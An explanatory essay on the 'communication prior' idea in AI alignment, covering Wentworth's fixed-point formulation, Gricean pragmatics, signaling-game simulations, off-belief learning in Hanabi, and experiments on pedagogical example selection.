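# Communication priors: learning from feedback as a deliberate message

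## What it means to treat feedback as communication

A communication prior is a learner's assumption that the person giving it feedback chose that feedback to make the learner believe something. People make the same assumption in ordinary talk and in word games. In Codenames, for example, one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which of the words on the table it covers. Suppose the clue is "blue", and the table holds "sky", "sapphire" and "water". "Blue" suits sky and water about as well as it suits sky and sapphire, but an experienced teammate will choose sky and sapphire, because a player who had sky and water in mind would probably have said "weather". The meaning of "blue" doesn't exclude water, so the teammate excludes it by reasoning about why the other player didn't use the better clue for that pair.

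John Wentworth (2020) used this example in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* to introduce a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Computers generally take instructions literally. Wentworth suggested that an AI system should instead treat "I want X" the way the teammate treats the clue, as words somebody chose, and use that choice as evidence about what the person wants.

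The teacher is the person or machine that chooses a message, and the learner is the person or machine that draws conclusions from it. The message may be a sentence, an example, a demonstration, a reward or a written objective. A literal learner updates only on the message's content, while a learner with a communication prior also updates on the fact that the teacher chose that message.

### Updating on a clue

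The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule turns that prior into a new probability once the evidence is in. If X is a possible meaning and M is the message, the rule is

P(X | M) = P(M | X) × P(X) / P(M)

P(X) is the prior. P(M | X), the likelihood, is the chance of getting this message if the teacher means X. Dividing by P(M), the overall chance of the message, makes the probabilities of all possible meanings add up to one.

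In the clue example, the teammate starts at 50% for each pair of words. A literal learner considers only whether "blue" fits each pair. It fits both, so the likelihoods are equal and the learner stays at 50%. A learner with a communication prior considers how often a player would say "blue" with each pair in mind. If players would say it 80% of the time for sky and sapphire, but 20% of the time for sky and water because they would say "weather" the rest of the time, then the probability of sky and sapphire rises to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is 80%.

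Both learners use the same rule and differ only in the likelihood they put into it. Both need to know what "blue" means, but the non-literal learner also needs to know something about the player, and the figures of 80% and 20% are only as accurate as that knowledge. If this player would never have thought of "weather", the extra confidence is a mistake. Wentworth remarks that anyone who has played Codenames knows that people do not reliably think through many levels of what their words imply.

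### Grice on meaning

The idea that a hearer understands words by recovering the intention behind them goes back to the philosopher H. P. Grice. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) begins with two uses of the verb "to mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient must have measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, but the conductor may be wrong. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural, and asked what distinguishes the second from the first.

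Grice concluded that a person means something by an act when they intend to produce a belief (or some other response) in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that very intention. Intending to make someone believe something is not enough. A murderer who drops another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to conclude that the other man did it, but the handkerchief does not mean this in the way a sentence would. Grice also compares showing Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being far too familiar with Mr. X's wife to showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he had found it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he thought the person who drew it was trying to tell him something, and not just doodling.

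A literal learner treats all feedback like photographs, which are informative however they were obtained. With a communication prior, the learner treats feedback like drawings and has to infer what the person who made them intended.

Grice's later work examined how a hearer gets from the words to the intention. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) separates what a person says from what the person "implicates", or conveys without saying. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a pupil a reference for a philosophy job and praises only his English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The reader can infer that the teacher is willing to cooperate, since he wrote at all, and that he knows more about his pupil and knows the reader wants more. So he must be leaving out something he would rather not write down, presumably that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

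The reasoning depends on what Grice called the cooperative principle, the expectation that people make their contributions fit the purpose of the exchange. When a motorist says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the motorist assumes that the garage is open, or at least may be, because the reply would otherwise be pointless. If the garage turns out to be shut, the passer-by said something true but implicated something false, which is one reason to distinguish the two. According to Grice, the hearer needs the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, some background knowledge, and the fact or supposition that both parties have all of this and know that they do. These shared assumptions are the common ground between teacher and learner, which a machine does not have by default.

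### Layers of thinking about each other

Grice's definition has one person thinking about what another will think about the first. Charlie Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, took this apart with the case of a driver who flashes his headlights to tell another driver to check hers. People have no reflex that makes them check their lights when they see a flash, so the signal works only through what each driver thinks about the other. Steiner counted four layers:

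1. The first driver thinks the other car's lights need checking, so he flashes his own.
2. The second driver knows that this is why he is flashing.
3. The first driver knows that she will read the flash in this way.
4. The second driver knows that he is flashing because he expects her to read it in this way.

The list could go on forever, but in practice it stops early. Steiner quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's guess that most people can keep track of about five or six such orders at best. Steiner saw two ways for a machine to deal with the regress. It could look for a model of people that another round of the reasoning would leave unchanged, or it could stop after a few rounds, ideally losing little. Steiner's post was about human values, in particular people's preferences about how others should model their preferences. Steiner was less hopeful about that case because each further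 layer seemed more complicated, whereas in communication the inner layers get simpler.

Researchers dispute whether people really go through these layers. *Metarepresenting in communication* (Mussavifard, 2023) describes a standard example in which Mary picks berries in front of Peter to show him that they are edible. On the usual Gricean account, Peter has to grasp that Mary intends him to believe that she intends him to believe that the berries are edible. Even ten-year-olds struggle with thoughts nested that deeply, yet far younger children communicate without trouble. Mussavifard explains this by arguing that an infant can recognize directly from signals such as eye contact and a special tone of voice that someone is addressing it, without inferring intentions about intentions.

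The number of layers of reasoning a teacher uses has practical consequences for a machine learner. If the learner assumes four layers when the teacher used one, it will infer hints that the teacher did not intend.

### The feedback that AI systems get

AI developers depend on feedback because they mostly cannot write down what they want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is an introduction to the technique of that name, which developers use to fit language models to people's preferences. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Lambert calls the preference data a proxy signal, which stands in for a precise statement of human wishes that nobody can supply.

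The three usual forms of feedback are comparisons, rewards and demonstrations. In a comparison, the person says which of two pieces of behaviour is better. A reward is a judgment of a single piece of behaviour, given as a number on a scale or as a plus or minus. In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the system tries to work out what the person was aiming at. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, add corrections, where the person improves on something the system did, and descriptions, where the person judges a general feature of behaviour.

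Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula can cover most of these kinds of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody lays the options out. Someone who demonstrates a route across a room, for example, has chosen it over every other route. The probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where r(c) is how much the person values the behaviour it stands for and β measures how reliably they pick the option they value more. With β set to 1, a person choosing between two routes will pick the one they value more about 73% of the time if the difference in value is one unit, and about 95% of the time if it is three. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's values from the choice.

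For comparisons and demonstrations this is still a literal reading. The formula describes a person who picks the behaviour they like, with occasional mistakes, without thinking about what the learner will conclude. Instructions can be read less literally. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, so a robot that considers the alternative sentences will infer that it should go somewhere by a dry route. Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula yields this inference unmodified when the options are the sentences the person could have used.

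They also separate what people purposely communicate from what they "leak". A robot can learn something about a household's preferences from shoes lined up neatly by the door, although nobody lined them up for the robot. This is evidence of the photograph kind, and a robot that read the shoes as a message would be mistaken. So a communication prior is the right assumption for only some of the evidence a learner gets.

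People who train robots by reward seem to think that they are sending messages. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of how observers understand learning robots, cites earlier work suggesting that human teachers interpret the robot's behaviour as a response to what they meant to convey. But the robot is adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward, without interpreting that reward as a message.

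### The exchange of November 2020

The proposal for a communication prior grew out of a discussion of unreliable feedback. In November 2020 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on how a machine could learn correct behaviour when no source of information about it is fully reliable. Teachers make mistakes, demonstrations are clumsy, dictionaries contain misprints, and a reward signal may get corrupted on its way to the learner. Demski's main example was language. Children hear many faulty sentences and still learn to tell them from correct ones, though no one can give them a complete set of rules.

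Jérémy, who reviewed the post with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objected that language has no single correct usage to converge on, since journalism and fiction follow different norms. His objection seems fair, but it concerns the example, and the reviewers accept the worry about feedback.

A system that treats every label as true will learn the labellers' errors. The simplest remedy is to design it to expect some errors. Metz and colleagues mention an influential 2017 experiment in which simulated feedback had a fixed 10% chance of being reversed. Such random errors are harmless in the long run, because enough correct labels will outweigh them. But more labels won't correct errors that all the labellers share. If every labeller favours long answers because they look thorough, the system will only become more confident that longer answers are better. Demski's follow-up post, *Four Motivations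 for Learning Normativity*, concludes that because of systematic human biases, the system should be able to revise how it interprets feedback.

In a comment on the first post, Wentworth said he had thought about what looked to him like the same problem a few years earlier, and his solution was to have the system assume that someone is trying to communicate with it. In the idealised version, a teacher picks the message that will give the learner the most confidence in the right answer. Real people are not that good at it, so Wentworth replaced the ideal teacher with a rough model of a human who thinks the message will have this effect. The message could be training data, or even the system's own source code, since a programmer also wrote that expecting it to do something in particular. If the code contained a slip that left the system basically working, the system might notice that the slip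 was not what the programmer had meant.

This human model, the learner's assumed rule for how a person turns wants into messages, also determines whether the approach helps with errors that raters share. If the model includes the raters' weakness for long answers, the learner can discount it. Otherwise, the learner will treat the preference for length as sincere, and may infer even more from it than a literal learner would.

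Wentworth's full post followed within days and illustrated the idea with a small guessing game with three objects and three messages. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that the technique was already common at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and listed several papers. Researchers are still developing it, for instance in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). Wentworth agreed that the ideas overlapped a good deal, but he thought his approach was distinctive because it treated everything as a message, including the code.

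The post makes two main claims. First, the endless regress of "what does the teacher expect me to infer" reduces to a single calculation, the search for a fixed point, which is a pair of teaching and learning rules that another round of mutual reasoning would leave unchanged. Second, there may be a basin of attraction around the right answer, so a system that starts with a roughly correct model of people would end up in the same place as one that starts with an exact model.

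Wentworth wrote that the idea "solves basically none of the core problems of alignment". It still requires a good enough model of a human, and an AI design whose goals survive when the system builds its own successors. He thought the biggest obstacle was the need for what he called a pointer to human values, a way to specify inside the machine which thing in the world the messages are supposed to be about. He thought nobody yet knew even what form such a pointer would take, which makes it hard to say what would count as getting it roughly right. Demski worried that the learner would be stuck with whatever model of communication its designers had built in.

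## Updating on the fact that the message was chosen

The guessing game in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* is small enough to solve by hand. The teacher holds a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants the learner to work out which. The teacher sends one message, chosen from three: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Both players know the possible objects and messages, and the learner starts by thinking each object is equally likely. "This is not a pipe" is true of all three objects, so a learner who takes messages literally gets nothing from it.

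Wentworth uses quotation marks to separate the words from the fact. M is the fact that the object is red, and "M" is the event that the words "My object is red" appear on the screen. A literal learner treats the words as if they were just the fact, so its guess, written P0(X | "M"), is simply what Bayes' rule gives for P(X | M):

| P0 | Triangle | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "round" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
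| "red" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "not a pipe" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each row adds up to 1. The highest number in each column shows which message a teacher should send to a literal learner. For the circle it is "round", which gives the right answer a probability of 1. For the triangle it is "red", at 1/2. The only message for the square is "not a pipe", at 1/3. So even if the teacher always picks the best message, a literal learner is right only 11 times in 18, or about 61%.

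The learner can do better if it knows that the teacher picks messages this way. It keeps each entry of P0 where the message is the best one for that object, sets the others to zero, and rescales each row to add up to 1. "Red" can no longer mean the circle, because a teacher with the circle would have said "round". "Not a pipe" can no longer mean the circle or the triangle, since both have better messages. With the resulting P1, the learner is always right.

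| P1 and P2 | Triangle | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "round" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "red" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "not a pipe" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A cleverer teacher would choose messages to suit P1 instead of P0, and the learner can take that into account too. But the best message for each object is the same under P1 as under P0, so the next table, P2, and every table after it are identical to P1.

### The general rule

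Each round of this reasoning follows one rule:

Pk+1(X | "M") = (1/Z) × P("M" maximises Pk(X | "M") | X) × P0(X | "M")

Z is the number that makes the row add up to 1. The middle factor is the probability that "M" is the best message for a teacher with object X, when the learner interprets messages using Pk. For an ideal teacher, this probability is either 1 or 0.

Wentworth uses P0 as the last factor in every round, rather than the previous round's result, because the learner would otherwise count the same evidence twice. P1 is zero wherever a message was not the best one under P0, so any message that is best under P1 was also best under P0. Learning that the teacher chose the best message under P1 therefore already includes the evidence from the earlier round, and multiplying the new factor into P1 would count that evidence again. P0 has to stay because it carries the literal content of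 the message.

The double counting is harmless with an ideal teacher, since multiplying by 1 or 0 twice gives the same result as doing it once, but it matters with real people. In the Codenames example, the clue "blue" made the teammate 80% sure of sky and sapphire. A teammate who applied the same evidence twice would become 94% sure without having learned anything new.

When another round changes nothing, Pk and Pk+1 are the same table, and both can be called P. Writing 1[...] for a factor that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, the rule becomes

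P(X | "M") ∝ P0(X | "M") × 1["M" maximises P(X | "M")]

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Wentworth's fixed-point formula, and the factor in brackets is what he formally calls the communication prior. Because P appears on both sides, the formula is a test that a table can pass or fail, and more than one table may pass.

### A second table that passes the test

Exactly two tables pass in this game. One is P1. In the other, "round" and "red" both mean the circle, and "not a pipe" covers the triangle and the square.

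| Second fixed point | Triangle | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "round" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "red" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "not a pipe" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

We can check this by reading down the columns again. For the circle, "round" and "red" tie at 1, and the formula counts both as best. For the triangle, "red" now gives the right answer probability 0, so the best message is "not a pipe", at 1/2. The square still has only "not a pipe". Keeping the entries of P0 for these best messages and rescaling the rows gives the same table.

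There are no others, because only the meaning of "red" can vary. "Round" is true only of the circle. "Not a pipe" is the only true message for the square, so a learner who hears it can never rule out the square. If the learner has any doubt that "red" means the circle, a teacher with the circle will prefer "round". "Red" can then only mean the triangle, which leaves "not a pipe" for the square. If the learner has no doubt that "red" means the circle, a teacher with the triangle has to use "not a pipe".

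With the second table, the learner always recognises the circle but has to guess at random between the triangle and the square. It is right 2/3 of the time on average, which is only slightly more often than the literal learner, whereas with the first table it is always right. Neither player can improve this alone, so both would have to switch at the same time. A teacher who starts saying "red" for the triangle will mislead the learner, and a learner who starts taking "red" to mean the triangle will be wrong, because so far teachers have said it only for the circle.

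### Games in which any code will do

The philosopher David Lewis studied games like this in his 1969 book *Convention*, except that his signals start with no meaning. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, explain his model with the story of Paul Revere's lanterns. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British army is coming but can't act on it. Revere can act but sees only the church tower. The sexton hangs one lantern if the army comes by land and two if it comes by sea, and Revere prepares accordingly. The sexton's rule and Revere's rule form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither man can do better by changing only his own rule.

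The opposite code would have worked just as well. Skyrms (2008) explains in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that the meaning of the signals is purely conventional, and swapping the signals in a perfect code gives another perfect code. With three states and three signals, there are six perfect codes. Worse codes can be stable too. In a "pooling" equilibrium, the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver ignores it. In a "partial pooling" equilibrium, the sender uses one signal for two of the states, as the teacher does in the second table above.

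Wentworth writes that the formula leaves P "extremely underdetermined", because the players could map messages to objects however they liked, as long as they respected the literal content and both knew the mapping. The problem is mild in his own game, where the messages' literal meanings rule out five of the six perfect codes. "Round" can only mean the circle, so "red" must mean the triangle.

*Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation* (Franke, 2011) gives a better illustration, from linguistics. It analyses the sentence "You may take an apple or a pear", which people normally understand to mean that either fruit is allowed. Suppose the speaker could also have said "You may take an apple" or "You may take a pear", and that the possible states are "only the apple", "only the pear" and "both". In standard logic, the "or" sentence is true in all three states,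 and each shorter sentence is true in two. Three perfect codes use only true sentences. In one of them, "You may take an apple or a pear" means that only the apple is allowed, and "You may take an apple" means that both fruits are. No one talks like that, but the code never fails, and Franke found that the usual ways of narrowing down equilibria in game theory do not exclude it.

Franke solves this by starting the reasoning from literal meaning. The simplest speaker says anything true, and the simplest hearer takes every sentence at face value. A slightly more sophisticated player gives the best response to one of these, the next gives the best response to that player, and so on. Franke proved that this process always reaches a fixed point in a finite game, but which one it reaches can depend on whether it starts from the simplest speaker or the simplest hearer.

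Wentworth's sequence works the same way. It starts at P0, so it reaches the first table rather than the second. The fixed-point formula doesn't require that starting point, so the players must already share it. Wentworth notes that once one player uses the sequence and the other knows this, neither has a reason to do anything else. How far off the starting point can be before the learner reaches a different result is a separate question. One reader suggested in the comments that developers could establish the starting point through training, by teaching a model literal statements first and then adding one layer of inference at a time.

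### What happens without literal meaning

Simulations of Lewis's games suggest how much the literal starting point matters. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) had simple learners invent a code by trial and error. The sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls marked with signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls marked with acts. Each draws a ball from the relevant urn, and if the act suits the state, each puts the ball back with another of the same kind. With two states, they always reached a perfect code. With three states, 9.6% of runs failed to find one in a million plays. These runs settled at a success rate of about 2/3, with two signals for one state and a single signal shared by the other two, as in the second table. The failure rate rose to 22% with four states and 59% with eight.

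Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, found the same trap in a model of evolution where strategies that do better than average become more common. In the three-state game, about 4.7% of random starting populations ended in partial pooling, again with an average payoff of 2/3. Small changes to these models make the trap easier to avoid. In the evolutionary model, a little random mutation makes perfect codes more likely. In Barrett's model, one spare signal cut the failure rate from 12% to 1.5%, and with two spare signals none of 200 runs failed.

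These learners have no communication prior and don't reason about each other, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often a system built to Wentworth's design would go wrong. But they do show that two players with identical interests can still get stuck on a poor code. Even the successful runs ended in arbitrary codes. Barrett saw every possible pairing of signals and states, so a sender from one run would usually fail with a receiver from another.

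### Off-belief learning

That failure is a practical problem for AI systems that must cooperate with partners they have never met. Developers usually train these systems by self-play, in which a system practises with copies of itself, and the copies develop private codes that no one else understands. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by controlling where the mutual reasoning starts.

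In off-belief learning, an agent chooses the move that would be best if all past moves had been random and everyone were going to play well from now on. A random player has no reasons for its moves, so the agent infers nothing from a partner's choice of move. It still learns whatever the rules of the game guarantee. If a partner hints that a card is green, the card is green, even if the partner chose the hint at random. Hu and colleagues call such information "grounded". This agent is called level 1. In Wentworth's terms, it interprets messages by P0 when it is the learner, and it chooses the messages that work best on a literal learner when it is the teacher. A level 2 agent assumes that level 1 players made the past moves, which corresponds to P1, and further levels continue in the same way.

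Hu and colleagues proved that each level has only one solution once the level below is fixed, as long as the agents choose with at least a little randomness. So in principle, two groups could train such agents separately and the agents would still understand each other.

Hu and colleagues first tested this on a game where Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns them 10 points and a wrong guess loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light, which has no agreed meaning, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Either player can also end the game for a small fixed reward. Agents trained by self-play used the light. When agents from different runs were paired, about half of the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored minus 10, because half the agents had learned that "on" meant dog and half that it meant cat. Level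 1 agents always removed the barrier, so they needed no shared code and scored 5 with any partner, half of what a shared code would have earned them.

The larger test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. The table gives average scores in two-player games, out of a maximum of 25. SAD is an earlier self-play method, tested here with a different network, so its scores are only roughly comparable. Other-Play is an earlier attempt to make separately trained agents compatible. The human-like partner is a program trained to imitate how people play.

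| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With a human-like partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

An agent that only interprets messages literally scores almost 21 points, which is surprisingly good. Adding one round of inference raises the score by more than two points, whether the partner is a copy of the agent or the human-like one, and the next two rounds add less than one point. But with a program that signalled mainly through the numbers on the cards, deeper reasoning lowered the score from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4. The results support starting from literal meaning when the partner is unknown, but they give less support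 for reasoning very deeply.

### Messages that nobody should have sent

Wentworth's formula fails when the learner hears a message that is not the best one for any object. This doesn't happen in his game, but it could if the teacher could also say "My object is blue", which is true only of the square. The best message would then be "round" for the circle, "red" for the triangle and "blue" for the square, so "not a pipe" would never be the best message. If the learner heard it anyway, every entry in that row would be zero, which makes Z zero too, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

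The usual fix is to assume that the teacher is noisy and occasionally sends a message that isn't the best. Every message then has a nonzero probability, so the division works. But the learner's conclusion depends on the kind of noise. Suppose first that the teacher picks a message at random one time in a hundred. "Not a pipe" is then equally likely with each object, so the learner returns to P0, which gives each object a probability of 1/3.

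Now suppose that the teacher chooses messages in proportion to how well they would work on a literal learner. A teacher with the triangle would say "not a pipe" 40% of the time, because the alternative, "red", is not much better. A teacher with the square would say it 25% of the time, and one with the circle 18%. A learner who knows this will assign a 48% probability to the triangle, 30% to the square and 22% to the circle. The same unexpected message now makes the triangle most likely, only because the assumption about how teachers make mistakes has changed.

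In *RSA vs IBR*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that a result in linguistics can depend on this choice. He rebuilt Franke's account of "You may take an apple or a pear" with hearers who assign probabilities to interpretations instead of settling on one. After one round of reasoning, a speaker who wants to convey that both fruits are allowed does better with either "You may take an apple" or "You may take a pear" than with the "or" sentence. So no speaker in the model uses the "or" sentence, and the next hearer has no way to interpret it.

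Schwarz first let that hearer keep the prior of 1/3 for each state. All three sentences then give "both" a probability of 1/3, so a speaker who means "both" has no reason to avoid "or". Speakers who mean a single fruit still prefer to name just that fruit. Within another round, "or" comes to mean that both are allowed, which is how people understand it. But the derivation fails if the hearer assumes a noisy speaker instead, if the hearer thinks the apple slightly more likely than the pear, or if speakers prefer shorter sentences. Schwarz concluded that it rests on too many dubious assumptions, and that seems right.

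Hu and colleagues ran into a practical version of the gap in the cat and dog game, where their higher-level agents began to differ from one run to the next, although in theory they should have been identical. Some situations came up so rarely that the agents had little to learn from, and each level amplified the errors of the level below. Hu and colleagues suggest making the agents choose more randomly, so that rare situations come up more often.

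A learner can also take an unexpected message as a sign that it has misjudged the teacher. Franke's example is "Martha is in love with Alf or Bert". A speaker who knew whom Martha loves could always say something better, naming Alf, Bert, or both. A sensible hearer therefore gives up the assumption that the speaker knows, rather than concluding that the speaker has blundered. In Franke's model, once the hearer allows for unsure speakers, the obvious use of the sentence is to convey that Martha loves one of the two and the speaker can't tell which. Similarly, a teacher who says "This is not a pipe" when "My object is blue" was available may never have noticed that "blue" was on the list, in which case the object is probably the square.

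## Learning from examples that a teacher picked

People often teach with examples instead of statements. A parent who wants a child to learn what a dog is will point at some dogs. Taken literally, each example shows only that this particular animal is a dog. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) explain that how much a learner can conclude from an example depends on how somebody picked it.

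If somebody picks a thing in the room at random and says whether it belongs to the concept, the learner can only rule out concepts that don't fit the answer. Shafto and colleagues call this weak sampling. In strong sampling, somebody picks at random from the things that belong to the concept, which gives the learner reason to favour narrower concepts that fit the example. If the room holds twenty animals, five of them dogs, the chance of picking a particular dog is one in five when the concept is "dog" and one in twenty when it is "animal". Seeing that dog multiplies the odds of "dog" over "animal" by four. In pedagogical sampling, a teacher who knows the concept chooses an example based on what the learner will conclude from it. A learner who expects this has a communication prior about examples.

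### A game on three squares

Shafto and colleagues describe the two sides with a pair of formulas, in which h is the concept and d is the set of examples:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The exponent α is the teacher's greediness, or how strongly the teacher favours the examples that work best. With α at 0 the teacher picks at random among true examples, and with a very large α always picks the best one, like Wentworth's ideal teacher. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1, so a teacher is twice as likely to pick an example that leaves the learner twice as confident in the right answer. They prefer this to always picking the best example because a real teacher may be slightly wrong about what the learner believes. They start from random sampling and apply the two formulas in turn until the probabilities reach a fixed point.

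Their example is a line game played on three squares in a row. The teacher has a line that covers one, two or three neighbouring squares, and labels two of the squares "in" or "out". If the left square is in and the right square is out, the line may cover the left square alone or the left and middle squares. A literal learner gives each possibility a 50% probability.

A teacher whose line covered only the left square had better options. Labelling the left square "in" and the middle one "out" would have settled the matter, and so would labelling the middle and right squares "out". If the line covers the left and middle squares, any two labels leave a second possibility open, so the teacher has no favourite. With α at 1, the teacher picks as follows:

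| Squares that the teacher labels | Line covers left only | Line covers left and middle |
|---|---|---|
| Left and middle | 40% | 33% |
| Middle and right | 40% | 33% |
| Left and right | 20% | 33% |

A learner who knows this will put the probability of the longer line at (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/5), or 62.5%. Further rounds of this reasoning move the probability towards 100%. A pedagogic teacher picks examples for their effect on a literal learner, and a pedagogic learner assumes that the teacher does this.

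### Rectangles, lines and causes

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a larger version of this game. Some students first played the teacher, who saw a rectangle on a board and clicked on two points, which the computer marked as inside or outside. Two opposite corners determine a rectangle, and a point just outside an edge rules out most larger rectangles. After adjusting for area, 87% of the clicks inside the rectangle were in its corners, compared with 50% expected from random clicking. Of the clicks outside, 97% were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle.

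All the students then guessed rectangles from pairs of points. When both points were inside the true rectangle, students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw a rectangle with them in its corners. Students who had picked the points themselves, without seeing the rectangle, did not. The two groups saw different points, though, which may explain part of the difference.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Twenty-eight students looked through 27 cards, each showing a line, and picked three to teach someone else how the lengths varied. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line, whereas random picking would mostly give three medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three cards and judged whether lines of other lengths belonged to the same category. The researchers told some of them that a teacher had picked the cards and others that the cards were a random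 sample. Each explanation was true for some people and false for others.

People who believed a teacher had picked the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths, whichever kind of cards they saw. That is reasonable, because a teacher would have included the extremes, while a random sample of three probably misses them. The range was narrowest for people who saw random cards but believed a teacher had picked them. Random cards tend to be close together in length, and these people treated them as if they marked the limits.

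In the third experiment, 86 students taught or learned how three variables cause one another. If someone switches on A twice and B and C come on both times, A may cause both directly, or it may cause B, which causes C. A teacher who wanted to show the chain would also have switched on B, to show that it causes C. Students who thought a teacher had chosen the two tests favoured the direct explanation more than students who thought the tests came from someone still learning how the variables were connected. The difference was borderline among students who had not taught first.

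Teaching experience also mattered in the first experiment. Across both experiments, students who had played the teacher showed all seven of the effects that Shafto and colleagues predicted for learners, compared with four for students who hadn't. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people remember which examples work well instead of reasoning about the other person's reasoning each time. That would explain how people can behave like pedagogic learners without working through the model's layers of reasoning.

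What counts as a good example also depends on the learner's abilities. In an older study that Shafto and colleagues reanalysed, people teaching a boundary between hard-to-distinguish shapes chose examples well away from the boundary. The model gives the same result once its learner sees the shapes imprecisely. But a learner who expected examples near the boundary, as in the rectangle game, would put it in the wrong place.

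### What the teacher leaves out

A learner can also draw conclusions from examples that the teacher did not give. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues studied this in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* with 85 children aged four to six and a toy made of coloured pipes. One tube squeaked when pulled, and the toy also had a hidden light, a pad that played music and a mirror inside a tube.

In the taught group, the experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak twice. In a second group she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third she claimed to have just found the toy, pulled the tube as if by accident, acted surprised and pulled it again. A fourth group saw no function. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

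| Group | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 | Share of time on the squeaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 s | 4.00 | 0.72 | 68% |
| Interrupted | 180 s | 5.30 | 1.30 | 53% |
| Accident | 133 s | 5.90 | 1.20 | 38% |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.15 | 1.15 | – |

The taught children explored less than the other groups, whose data Bonawitz and colleagues pooled for their statistical tests. The taught children played for nearly as long as those who saw the accident, but spent most of that time on the squeaker.

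According to the model, this is the right inference. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy also lights up. An accidental squeak has nothing to do with the light, so the child's estimate should stay at 50%. But if a teacher who knows the toy would show its light 90% of the time if it had one, then seeing the teacher show only the squeak should lower the estimate to 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or about 9%. The interruption weakens this inference because the experimenter might have been about to show something else.

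In a second experiment, 64 children watched the demonstration under different conditions. Children whom the experimenter taught directly tried 3.1 kinds of action on average. Those who overheard her teaching another child tried not many more, 3.9, but those who overheard her teaching their own parent tried 5.3. Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted this, since a teacher chooses examples to suit what the pupil already knows, and another child probably knows about as much as the listener does. They admit that children may have paid less attention to a lesson for their parent, but those children learned about the squeaker just as well.

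The drawback is that the taught children missed other functions of the toy. The experimenter knew about the light, the music and the mirror but deliberately didn't mention them. An honest teacher who knew only about the squeaker would have had the same effect, so a learner who overestimates the teacher's knowledge will wrongly conclude that there is nothing else to find. Even an expert can't demonstrate what nobody has discovered yet. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting learners explore before teaching them, at least where the teacher knows little or the subject is largely unexplored.

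### Showing a task and doing it

People change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 people to cross a grid of tiles to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. The participants knew which colours were safe in each round.

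Everyone earned a bonus for their own points. People in the "do" group had no other aim, so they were literal teachers, meaning that they acted on their goal without trying to inform anyone. People in the "show" group also knew that somebody else would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would add to their bonus.

The "do" group mostly took efficient routes. The "show" group wandered through several safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when safe white ones were available. They also walked back and forth, returning to already visited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 in the "do" group. These loops don't help someone reach the goal, but they make clear that the colour is safe. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations carry this extra meaning only if both people understand that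 the demonstrator is trying to convey something.

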